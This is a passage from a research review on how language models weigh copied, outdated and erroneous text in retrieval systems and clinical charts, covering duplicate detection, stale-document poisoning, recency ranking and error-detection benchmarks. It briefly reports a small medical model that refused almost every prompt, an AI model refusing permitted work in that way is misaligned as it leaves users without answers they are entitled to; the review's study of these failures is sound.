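Three reprints led the two small models to accept the claims, and the note about a shared source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted claims from a single report, so copies could have little further effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 0.64 to 0.76 was not statistically significant, but it accepted all the claims when the three reports used different words. Different wording could indicate separate reporting, but it could also come from rewording a copy.

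Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies once the prompt included a note that the copies shared one source. If it had simply counted the copies as one source, its acceptance rate would have returned to about 0.64, the rate for a single report. With the note, it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning. If a hospital labelled copied text in this way, the model might reject correct statements too.

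The small models did not simply count copies either. Both accepted fewer lies with ten copies than with three, and Llama 3.2 accepted none when all three copies came from the same outlet. Some of phi4's drop came from answers that ran past the length limit and were counted as rejections, but its acceptance still fell when those answers were excluded. More repetition therefore does not always make a model more likely to accept a claim, and the effect of three copies in one experiment does not reliably predict the effect of thirty in a chart.

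### Can newer models discount copies?

Some models can discount repeated claims almost perfectly if the prompt tells them how the reports depend on each other. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. The prompt stated how often a report was right and how strongly reports from one source were correlated, so there was an exact correct answer. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.702 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 weighted them at 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 1.702, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them at 2.640. When the three reports were pure copies, and so worth only one report together, Haiku weighted them at 2.914, almost as if they were independent. GPT-6 Luna, another small model, made too little use of the reports in general.

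Shao and colleagues found that a common remedy, telling a model to count each source once, can make its answers worse. They told models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports carried the same source label but had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. Their root-mean-square error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. The same instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were actually copies.

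A chart does not come with a stated correlation, so a model would have to recognize that two passages share an origin and then use that fact. It may do the first without the second. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 two reports of the same medical trial. In three sets of cases, the model correctly identified which publication was independent in all ten attempts per set. When it weighed the evidence in separate calls, it gave the second report of the same trial too much weight in all five attempts per set. In later sets, an instruction to group reports by study reduced this error from four attempts in five to none. The number of cases was small, but the model could clearly identify the shared origin and did not use it in weighing the evidence until instructed to.

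Splitting text into several records can have a similar effect, even when nothing repeats. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same 160 words as either one record or four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by about 10 to 33 percentage points. RAG systems routinely split documents into pieces, so a long document could gain weight just by filling more of the search results.

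However, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models gave exact repetitions much less weight than their responses to single messages would predict. Most of them are therefore somewhat sensitive to copying, but this sensitivity varies too much between models and prompts for a hospital or newsroom to rely on it.

### Finding copies before the model reads them

The alternative is to remove copies first, usually with a near-duplicate detector that compares short runs of words. Metales and colleagues broke the opening of each article into every sequence of five consecutive words. They defined the similarity of two articles as the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. Checking every pair among 200,000 articles would require about 20 billion comparisons, so they used MinHash, which estimates similarity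 from a short list of numbers for each article (64 in this case). A lookup procedure then picks out likely matches, and the detector links articles with an estimated similarity of about 0.6 or more.

Light editing barely affects this measure. A 300-word article contains 296 five-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 291 of 301 different sequences, a similarity of 0.97. But changing every fifth word alters every sequence and reduces the similarity to zero, although 80% of the words are the same. Paraphrasing changes the text even more. The detector linked 92% of reprints that were missing their first line and last third, but none of the 200 articles that phi4 had reworded. It also missed every rewrite by Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

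Metales and colleagues therefore added a test of whether a later report contains new names, numbers or quotations. If fewer than 40% of these items are new, the report counts as a copy. The test caught 91% of phi4's plain rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of articles that journalists had based on the same source as another article, because journalists usually add their own details.

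They then inserted claims into real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. The share of reworded lies it accepted fell from 0.67 to 0.14, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, the share of reworded lies accepted fell by a similar amount, but the share of true claims accepted fell by 10 points because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too.

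Neither detector would be safe to use on a patient's chart without changes. Suppose a doctor copies yesterday's long note and changes "continue heparin" to "heparin stopped". The two notes are nearly identical, so a program that kept only the first would delete the correction. The test for new names would not help, because both lines name the same drug. Metales and colleagues acknowledge this weakness with the example of a minister who "confirmed" something in one report and "denied" it in another.

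### How TRACE shortens a chart

*Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a two-part program that removes passages within notes instead of discarding whole notes.

The first part uses records kept by Epic, the EHR system, which list the templates and earlier notes that went into each note. They do not show which words came from where, so TRACE has to work that out:

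1. It retrieves the text of every listed template and earlier note.
2. It finds the longest run of characters that one of these sources shares with the new note, then repeats the search in the text on either side of the match. It does this for each source separately.
3. It joins matches with only blank space between them and ignores any match shorter than 50 characters.
4. It deletes all the template text. For copied text, it keeps the first occurrence and deletes the later ones.

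The second part finds repetition not captured in Epic's records, such as text in notes written outside Epic. It splits notes into sentences and paragraphs and checks those with at least 50 characters, not counting spaces. If a passage appears in the charts of more than five patients, TRACE treats it as a template and deletes it. If a passage appears more than once in one patient's chart, TRACE again keeps only the first occurrence.

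TRACE removed 47.3% of the text in the full charts of 1,000 patients (435,797 notes). Cahoon and colleagues estimate that if a model read each patient's whole chart once per visit, this could save a large hospital between $1 million and $13.6 million over three years, depending on the model.

In a test of whether shortening notes removed useful information, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted facts from the original and shortened versions. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false facts, changed after shortening by an average of +0.004 across 13 facts about liver transplant patients and −0.009 across seven facts about pregnancy and birth. TRACE had removed only 24% of the text in the transplant group and 31% in the pregnancy group, so the results do not show that removing 47.3% of a chart's text would have as little effect.

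Doctors reviewed samples of the passages that TRACE had marked as templates and judged that clinicians had typed between 0.3% and 6.6% of the characters. Cahoon and colleagues did not check how well TRACE identifies copied text because they had no reliable record of which words clinicians had pasted.

### What happens if only the first copy remains?

Keeping the first copy saves space and removes the false impression of agreement. It can also make stale text easier to recognise. Suppose the heparin line is part of a longer plan that doctors paste every day. After TRACE, the plan appears only in the first note that contained it, with that note's date. If a doctor typed "heparin stopped" on day 3, this is now the latest statement about the drug, and a model that prefers recent text will get the right answer. (On its own, "continue heparin" is too short for TRACE to remove, so every copy would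 remain.)

But if nobody wrote that the heparin had stopped, or if an entry was wrong from the start, the false original remains.

The reader also loses the later dates. If a doctor checked a treatment every day and pasted the same line each time, the shortened chart shows the line only on the first day. A treatment that is still running on day 7 looks the same as one that nobody has mentioned since day 1.

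The rule could create an error. Suppose the plan on day 1 includes the sentence "continue heparin 5,000 units under the skin every eight hours to prevent clots". On day 3 a doctor stops the drug because of bleeding, and on day 5 another doctor restarts it and pastes in the old sentence. The sentence is long enough that TRACE treats the second occurrence as a copy and deletes it. The last remaining statement is then that heparin was stopped, even though the patient is back on it.

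The extraction test would probably not reveal this problem. The 13 liver transplant facts covered whether patients had particular other illnesses, most of which last for years. Clinicians created the answer key by reading the patients' charts, so an error in a chart could have entered the key too.

Cohen and colleagues' simplest method, keeping only each patient's last note, has the opposite weakness. In the heparin example, it would keep the stale line, dated day 7, and discard the note that recorded the change. A better compromise may be to keep one copy of each statement with its first and last dates, but the last date would show when someone last pasted the statement, which may be later than when anyone last checked it.

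### Do copied notes make summaries worse?

The experiments on repetition seem inconsistent with *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, in which hospital summaries stayed about the same when copied notes made up to half of the record. This may be because repetition matters when claims conflict. A summary would probably mention a patient's pneumonia whether the chart recorded it twice or twenty times. But if one note records that heparin continues and another that it has stopped, extra copies of either could determine what the summary includes.

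This explanation does not fit all the evidence. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, copies of the lies led the small models to label them true even though no report contradicted them. But those models had to judge whether a claim was true, whereas a summariser can repeat a statement without judging it. Repetition may matter whenever a model has to make a decision, as it does when two notes conflict.

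The hospital result is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the copied text contained no planted error. The comparison therefore could not show whether copying makes a model more likely to repeat an error. It suggests only that the extra length from copying does little harm to a summary's overall quality.

None of these studies tests a chart in which a copied error conflicts with a single later correction. We also found no such test in a search of preprints posted since June 2025, though one may exist in the medical literature. We therefore do not know whether copying raises e, the error rate among a summary's supported claims.

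Results from undated tables or invented news reports may not apply to notes, because notes have dates. If the correction comes after all the copies, a model that gives more weight to recent text could get the right answer despite the repetition. In the heparin example, though, the copies are the newest text, so both repetition and recency favour the false statement.

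## What happens when a retrieved document is out of date?

Language models often follow an out-of-date document even when they would have given the right answer without it. Search systems are likely to retrieve such documents, because an old version matches a question about as well as its replacement does. Showing the model each document's date helps if it has both versions to compare, but does little if it has only the old one.

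### Why search returns old versions

Many RAG systems search by similarity of meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system does the same with the user's question, compares the lists (usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match) and gives the language model the closest passages.

Suppose a shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days and keeps both versions of the policy on file. A customer asks, "How long do I have to return this?" Both versions discuss returns and a time limit, and the question contains neither number, so the search gives them nearly the same similarity score. Incidental differences in wording then determine whether the customer is told 30 or 60 days. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) uses a similar example and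 points out that the search cannot tell the versions apart without information about time.

The same thing happens in real collections. *Policy Central* (2026), which describes a tool for finding conflicts in police policies, calls conflict "a logical relation, not a similarity one". In its library, two rules with contradictory minimums of 20 and 16 hours were each other's closest match.

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested retrieval on 468 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions, roughly what choosing at random would give, since the store held about two versions of each fact. Keyword search did slightly worse, at 59%.

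Many systems add a re-ranker, a second model that reorders the search results, but re-rankers can also place outdated passages above the right one. *FRESCO* (2026) tested 19 of them on questions about changing facts. For nearly all of them, 84% to 98% of the wrong passages ranked above the right one were outdated.

### Old documents can overturn correct answers

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested whether models ignore outdated documents they retrieve. They used 317 verified reversals, cases in which an answer that used to be correct no longer is: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. In law, the US Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended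 four decades of courts deferring to federal agencies under *Chevron*.

For each reversal, Ahmed and colleagues took an old and a current recommendation from dated official sources and presented them in the same format. The documents were very short, just a heading with the year followed by the recommendation. Each model answered the question first with no document and then with the old one. The poisoning rate is the share of its correct answers that the old document overturned:

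P_m = (1/|E_m|) Σ_{i ∈ E_m} 1[ŷ_m(q_i, d_i, t_stale) ≠ y_i*]

Here m is the model and E_m is the set of questions it answers correctly on its own. For question q_i, d_i is the old document, t_stale is a date after that document stopped applying, and y_i* is the current answer. The model's answer is ŷ_m, and 1[...] equals 1 if this differs from the current answer and 0 otherwise. If a model answers 50 questions correctly on its own and then gets 20 of them wrong when given the old document, its poisoning rate is 20/50, or 40%. The rate excludes questions the model already got wrong, so it measures harm done by the document rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

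Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, answered the medical questions with and without an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. Without the instruction, the old document overturned 16 of Llama's 53 correct answers (30%) and 19 of Qwen's 51 (37%). With the instruction, the figures rose to 35 (66%) and 38 (75%). Developers often give models similar instructions to rely on retrieved documents, in order to reduce hallucinations.

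Larger models were not reliably safer. With the instruction, the poisoning rate on medical questions was 91% for Llama 3.1 70B and 85% for Qwen2.5 72B. Rates were lowest on software questions, at 17% to 35% across the four open models. GPT-5.5 could answer at least 92% of the questions in every field unaided, but it lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%) when given an old document. That test probably included the instruction, so the 89% should be compared with the 66% and 75% above. GPT-5.5 did better in other fields, losing 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small.

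Ahmed and colleagues also gave six open models the current medical documents. No correct answer became wrong, and the models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without the documents. The models could therefore use documents well. But a model that followed every document it was given would get the same scores, so these results don't show that the models can judge which documents to trust.

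Asking a model whether a document is out of date may not help either. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 old medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. In a separate prompt, it still gave the old recommendation on 32 of the 53 questions that it could answer correctly without a document.

These tests are easier in one respect than summarising a patient's chart, because the model can already answer correctly without the document. If the question were whether a particular patient is on heparin today, E_m would be empty and the poisoning rate would be undefined. The model would have to work out from the chart alone which statements still apply.

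### Dates and end dates

To find out whether models can do this, Ahmed and colleagues selected 50 reversals for which official sources clearly identified when the old advice stopped applying. They showed each model the same old document twice and changed only the date on which it was supposed to be answering. One date fell while the advice still applied and the other fell afterwards. The applicability gap measures how much the model's reliance on the document changed:

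G_m = R_m(1) − R_m(0)

R_m(1) is the share of trials in which model m gives the old answer while the document is valid, and R_m(0) is the share after it has expired. The gap, R_m(1) − R_m(0), is 1 for a model that always switches at the right time and 0 for a model that ignores the expiry, whether it always trusts the document or never does.

The prompts contained either the dates alone or the dates with a sentence or small table explicitly stating when the advice stopped applying.

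| Model | Dates alone | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched to the current answer in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases when given dates alone, but in 47 to 50 when an end date was stated.

The low scores in the "dates alone" column partly reflect missing information. If a guideline is from 2015 and the question is from 2024, the dates don't show whether anyone withdrew the guideline in between, so the model would have to recall that from training. Once the prompt gives an end date, the model only has to compare two dates. Ahmed and colleagues found evidence inside the large models that they were doing something like this. Some of the components that carried the effect also contributed to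 ordinary date comparisons and to deciding whether a number was above a threshold.

The prompt also asked the models to judge whether the document applied and gave them two answers to choose from. A request for a summary normally does neither, so even a large model might overlook an end date when summarizing.

### Newer models with web search

The models in the date experiment came out in 2024. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with web search on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 49.3%.

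They then investigated why GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed. They checked whether the search had found the necessary pages, then asked the model again using only those pages. If it succeeded, they put the other search results back. The most common problem was that conflicting pages misled the models even when they had the evidence they needed.

In a more controlled test, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of pages that always included the right ones. It scored 70.8% with the right pages alone. Adding outdated pages lowered its score by only 6.3 percentage points. A mixture that also included pages on slightly different questions, often newer than the right page, lowered it by 15.3 points. The hardest mixture lowered it by 36.8 points. It added false pages and old pages with new publication dates, and hid the names of the websites.

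The loss of 6.3 points looks small next to the poisoning rates Ahmed and colleagues found. They supplied only the old document, whereas GPT-5.4-mini also had the current page and could choose the later of the two, which probably explains the difference. Extended reasoning may also have helped. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters without it, using *HoH*, the first large benchmark to label outdated documents. Performance fell by at least 20% when old passages accompanied the current ones.

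*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the conditions of a patient's chart by asking models about fictional companies, whose details they could not have learned in training. Each set of documents contained one correct document among outdated, false and irrelevant ones, and only the date distinguished an outdated document from a current one. Three small models answered 11% to 18% of questions correctly with five documents, and 7% to 11% with ten. Because the sets mixed outdated documents with other bad ones, the results do not show how much of the difficulty came from the outdated ones.

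Neither Ahmed and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. GPT-5.5 was included in the poisoning test but not the date experiment. The newest models may therefore handle dates much better than the table suggests.

### Ranking newer documents first

The simplest remedy is to favour recent documents. Ahmed and colleagues tried a re-ranker that gives each document this score:

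score = (similarity + recency)/2 + 0.1 × replacement

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the document and the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the document has explicit wording about one version replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the shop's index contains only its two refund policies, and neither contains such wording. The 30-day policy, from 2022, has a similarity of 0.82, and the 60-day policy, from 2025, has a similarity of 0.80. With recency factored in, the old policy scores 0.41 and the new one 0.90, so the new one ranks first. But if someone uploads the old file again and the system changes its date to 2026, the old policy scores 0.91 and the current one 0.40.

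Ahmed and colleagues tested the re-ranker with Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o on medical and legal questions, using one current and two outdated documents for each question. With correct dates, the re-ranker reduced the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points, but the rates were still 53% to 61%. Without dates, the benefit was small and one of the four rates rose slightly. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates.

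Putting the current version first may not be enough if the old one stays in the results. When Murshed sorted the top two search results by date, the current version came first for 92.5% of questions, up from 46.4%. Yet when models answered from the top five results without seeing dates, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%, and GLM-4.6's rose only from 61.1% to 67.7%. The order of the results seems to explain most of Qwen's drop, because reversing it turned a loss of 22.9 points into a gain of 13.9.

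Both models reached about 95% when Murshed showed the year beside each statement. This fits the results of Ahmed and colleagues, because these models usually had both versions and only had to pick the later one. In Murshed's data, the latest version was always correct.

Favoring recent documents is a problem when an old fact is still true. In a scheme by Xu, a document's time score halves every 30 days. On 60 invented topics, mostly workplace policies, combining this score with similarity reduced the share of stale answers from 35% to 6.7%. A version that also scored trustworthiness and links to other documents reduced it only to 13.3%. But after a year the time score is about 0.0002. Such a rapid decline might suit a policy that changes every few months, but in a patient's chart it would push a ten-year-old penicillin allergy down the results.

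### Keeping track of versions

A more precise approach is to record which version replaced which. Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, did this for software documentation:

1. A language model reads the first pages of each file to find its title and version.
2. The system groups files that are versions of the same document and puts them in order.
3. It stores each passage with its version number.
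4. It lists the changes between consecutive versions, using the published change log or, if there is none, a direct comparison of the files.
5. When a question arrives, a language model decides whether it concerns content, the list of versions or a change, and the system limits the search accordingly.

VersionRAG answered 90% of 100 questions correctly, and ordinary RAG answered 58%. On questions about a particular version, VersionRAG scored 100% and ordinary RAG 55%. The advantage was smaller with Llama 3 8B, a weaker language model, with which VersionRAG scored 55% and ordinary RAG 47%.

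This method suits software manuals because they have version numbers, which users often mention in their questions. But Thursday's clinical note doesn't replace Wednesday's. Both stay in the record, and the statements in each stop being true at different times, so a chart would need a date for each statement.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a store for AI agents in which each fact has a start date, an end date and a link to the fact that replaced it. Ordinary searches return only currently valid facts, but the old ones remain available for questions about the past. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), a store that tracked which facts replaced which produced no outdated values in 1,200 prompts. When the store ignored that information, 70.3% of prompts contained an outdated value.

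Such records help only if the search uses them. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five agent-memory systems with revoked policies and their replacements. Two of the systems returned both versions and ranked the revoked policy above the current one in every scenario. The agents received the text of the policies without their status or dates. In more than 40% of trials with these two systems, the agents took an action that the current policy prohibited. The nine models tested included GPT-5.5.

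The system must also recognise when two statements concern the same fact, which is hard when they use different names. One of Murshed's programs looked for a person's or organisation's full name. It put the current version first for 97.2% of questions when every statement used the full name, but for only 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. More flexible name matching recovered most of the loss. The same problem can arise in a medical chart, where one doctor may write "heparin", another "UFH" (for unfractionated heparin) and a third "anticoagulation".

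### When the newest statement is a copy

Preferring the newest statement fails if that statement is a copy of an old one, like the heparin line in the day 7 note. A recency filter would also have kept the outdated statements found in intensive care notes, because they were in that day's note.

*When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) measured this failure using 130 changes from software projects, each replacing an old value with a new one. A memory system that let each new statement replace the previous one answered 98.5% of questions correctly. When Yadav fed it the old statements again, word for word, as could happen when an agent rereads an old file, accuracy fell to 10.8%. The experiment used small models, one of which judged the answers, but a drop this large is unlikely to be a scoring error.

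Yadav also gives a short proof that no rule based only on the statements and their order can solve the problem. Suppose two patients' notes both contain, in order, "continue heparin", "heparin stopped" and "continue heparin". For one patient, a doctor pasted the last line from an old note and the drug is still off. For the other, a doctor restarted it. The two sequences are identical, so any fixed rule gives the same answer for both patients and is wrong about one. A more capable model can't avoid this error, because the text doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two cases.

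One workaround is never to reinstate a value after replacing it. This rule restored accuracy to 97.7% when Yadav repeated the old statements, but it would miss every real restart. Yadav, whose company develops a memory product, added the rule after seeing the failure and tested it on the same cases. A hospital could do better by checking where the entries came from. An EHR log might show whether the doctor typed or pasted the last line, and the drug orders would show whether anyone restarted the heparin.

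The date on a web page can be misleading, because a site can republish an old article with a new date. When Hu and colleagues gave outdated pages the dates of the correct ones and left the text unchanged, accuracy fell by 7.3 points, which shows that the models were relying partly on the dates.

### Why clinical statements rarely have an end date

A stated end date was the most effective aid in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, but they had chosen reversals that had end dates in official sources. Clinical notes rarely include one. A doctor who writes "continue heparin" on day 1 does not know when the drug will be stopped, because that depends on whether the patient starts walking, needs surgery or begins to bleed. When someone does stop it, the end date goes into the drug orders, and nobody goes back to add it to the earlier notes.

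Some clinical statements include a time limit, such as "antibiotics for seven days", although the plan may change on day 4. For others, a system could estimate how long they usually hold. A blood pressure reading may be out of date within hours and a diagnosis of pneumonia within weeks, while an allergy can last for life. But these estimates are averages and can be wrong for an individual patient. Other fields also lack reliable dates. *The Past Still Matters* (2025) reports that dates showing when data were valid are typically missing or inconsistent in large collections of versioned datasets.

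Software therefore needs a rule for handling undated statements. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a search system that can limit results to facts valid on a chosen date but always includes undated facts. This is a sensible default, because excluding them could remove much of a collection. In a patient's chart, though, an undated "continue heparin" would pass the filter for every date, including dates long after the patient had gone home.

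A hospital could get end dates for drugs from the orders. Software would link each line about heparin to its order and mark the line as expired when the order ended. This would not work for statements such as "patient declines surgery" or "awaiting cardiology opinion", which may have no matching entry in the structured data. The best available evidence for these may be the date someone first wrote the statement, and finding that date means tracing the copies back to the original note.

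## Can models tell when a record is wrong or contradicts itself?

Models can catch some errors in a record, but only when the false statement conflicts with other information available to them, and usually only when the prompt tells them to look for errors. They also flag many correct statements. Most tests use planted errors that could be detected with medical knowledge alone, so models that do well on these tests may still miss a plausible but outdated instruction such as "continue heparin".

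### What could reveal an error?

The table sorts source errors by the evidence that could expose them.

| What could reveal the error | Example |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | A note gives a daily dose 100 times larger than any patient takes. |
| Another note | The surgeons' note has "moves all extremities", but a nurse wrote that the patient cannot move either leg. |
| Structured data | The note has "continue heparin", but the drug orders show that a doctor stopped it. |
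| Nothing in the file | The family history lists breast cancer in the patient's mother, but it was an aunt who had it. |

A system can detect that the heparin line is wrong only if it also receives the drug orders. It could not detect the wrong family history even with more of the chart or a better model, because the same entry could be true in another patient's chart. As in Yadav's proof about pasted drug lines, a system has no basis for flagging one entry and not the other when the text is identical.

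Outside evidence made a large difference in an experiment with X-rays. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes RAD-LINTER, a model trained to compare a written report with evidence from the image. Its developers balanced the test so that no single input revealed the answer. RAD-LINTER flagged 97.7% of the inconsistent items and wrongly flagged only 0.6% of the consistent ones. Three systems that each received only one input scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

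For a clinical note, the outside evidence could be a transcript of the consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. These probably include omissions as well as false statements. Hospitals rarely have transcripts of old visits, so such errors can stay in a chart with nothing to contradict them.

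### Errors that medical knowledge could expose

Omar, Sorin and colleagues published a large test of whether models notice medically false statements in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to a summary of the study, *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, they ran more than 3.4 million prompts on 20 models. (A press release, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and more than a million prompts.) The false statements came from three collections:

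- real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation that two physicians had inserted
- 140 posts containing misinformation from public forums
- short invented cases that physicians had checked for realism.

The models accepted the false content in nearly a third of cases, even though the basic prompt told them to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, gives acceptance rates of 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the forum posts. Several models accepted an altered note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

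One of the study's senior authors, Eyal Klang, concludes in the press release that the wording of a claim influences these models more than its correctness does. The gap in acceptance between discharge notes and forum posts is weak evidence for this, because the two collections contained different claims. The posts included advice about rectal garlic, whereas one discharge note told patients to avoid citrus before laboratory tests, which is harder to recognise as false. A discharge note also surrounds the false line with genuine text. Acceptance was low for the invented cases, although these were clinical too.

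Better evidence comes from prompts that presented the same claims in different ways. Models accepted a claim more often when the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it. This is worrying because hospital records often carry a senior doctor's signature. In Hersh's case, two senior doctors co-signed notes with a heparin plan that nobody had carried out. When the prompt added that many people supported the claim, acceptance fell to about one in eight. The open appeal to popularity apparently acted as a warning, whereas plain repetition had swayed the models that Schuster and colleagues tested.

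Larger models usually did better. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false content on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o had the best usable result, accepting 10.6%. MediPhi, a small medical model, scored 0%, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3, from 2024, and Gemma 3, from 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

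These figures measure detection rather than ordinary summarising. People who request a summary of a discharge note do not normally warn that it may contain a fabrication. Without that warning, a model might repeat a false recommendation that it would have flagged if told to look, or it might omit the recommendation for lack of space. The 46.1% is therefore not an estimate of how often a summary would pass on the false advice.

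### Can models recognise a correct note?

Omar and colleagues' acceptance rate counts only missed errors, so a model that flagged every statement would get a perfect score. To measure false alarms, a test also needs correct notes. Much of the work uses MEDEC, a collection released for the 2024 MEDIQA-CORR competition. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) describes it as 3,848 texts, some based on exam questions and others on real notes. Each text is either correct or contains one error that trained annotators inserted by hand.

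Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to ten types of error and three languages in *MedErrBench*. For most cases, they took an exam question, kept the correct answer and one wrong option, and used language models to help write two versions of a clinical note, one with each answer. Clinicians then reviewed the results. One example error is prescribing heparin to a patient with heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous fall in blood platelets that heparin causes. Medical knowledge is enough to spot this error, but not to tell that a suitable heparin order had ended on day 3.

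Strong models find most of these errors but also raise many false alarms. *MedRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 458 short English texts, 243 of which contained an error. GPT-5 identified the sentence containing the error in 96.3% of those. But its F1 score for deciding whether a text contained an error was only 0.818, compared with 0.693 for a program that always answered "error". These figures imply that GPT-5 reported an error in about 44% to 50% of the 215 correct texts. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because clinicians did not systematically check the texts.

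*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) scores models on pairs of notes, which makes false alarms harder to overlook. The two notes in a pair differ by one sentence, which is wrong in one and right in the other. The model sees each note separately and gets credit only if it flags the wrong note and clears the correct one. Tossing a coin for each note would earn credit on 25% of pairs.

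Of 15 open models, 13 averaged below 25% across four test sets, and the best, Qwen 3-32B, scored 28.0%. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of the wrong notes but cleared only 7.2% of the correct ones, and it succeeded on 4.6% of pairs. On one English test set, the three models with the highest F1 scores had the three lowest pair scores. A hospital that chose a model by F1 could therefore get one that flags nearly every note.

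A score below 25% does not mean that a model knows less than a coin. Because the notes are almost identical, a model that tends to say "error" usually gives both the same answer and fails the pair. The pair scores and the individual scores are related as follows:

both right − both wrong = share of wrong notes flagged + share of correct notes cleared − 1

For Qwen 3-32B, the right-hand side is 0.694 + 0.514 − 1, or about 0.21. Since it got both notes right in 28% of pairs, it got both wrong in about 7%. When it gave the two notes different answers, it was right about 80% of the time. It could partly distinguish wrong notes from correct ones, but it gave both notes the same answer in most pairs.

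Zhang and Beheshti examined the pairs in which a model had flagged both notes as wrong, and found that the models had often still cited the relevant sentence. On the main English test set, the evidence cited from the note that contained the error overlapped with the false sentence in 69% of cases, compared with 12.6% for a sentence chosen at random. In 38% of these failures, the model cited the relevant sentence in both notes. This may not show much insight, since the sentence that names the diagnosis or treatment is the obvious one to cite.

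Telling the models to answer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous did not solve the problem. Seven of the 15 models went from flagging too many notes to flagging too few on at least one test set. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model in the study, succeeded on 42.3% of pairs in the main English set, more than any open model.

### Contradictions between notes

No benchmark seems to measure how well models notice contradictions between notes about the same patient. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) describes clinical researchers who used language models to extract facts from patients' notes. The models generally interpreted the notes well, but one item produced many conflicting answers, and the project had no method for reconciling them.

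The closest controlled evidence comes from news. For *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) added invented facts to real articles. In one example, one article names John Delcroft as the original singer of a fictional band and another names John Ashwren. They then asked 12 models for the singer's name and recorded whether the answer included one name, both or neither.

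Each model answered 2,400 such questions at each length. GPT-5.2 gave a single name every time with about 1,000 words of articles and gave both names 13 times with 25,000 words. None of the 12 models gave both names in more than 1% of answers at either length. Östling and Kurfalı told the models to answer with only a full name, which discouraged any mention of a conflict, and ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting. When they removed that instruction in a smaller experiment, the models reported more conflicts but still missed most of them.

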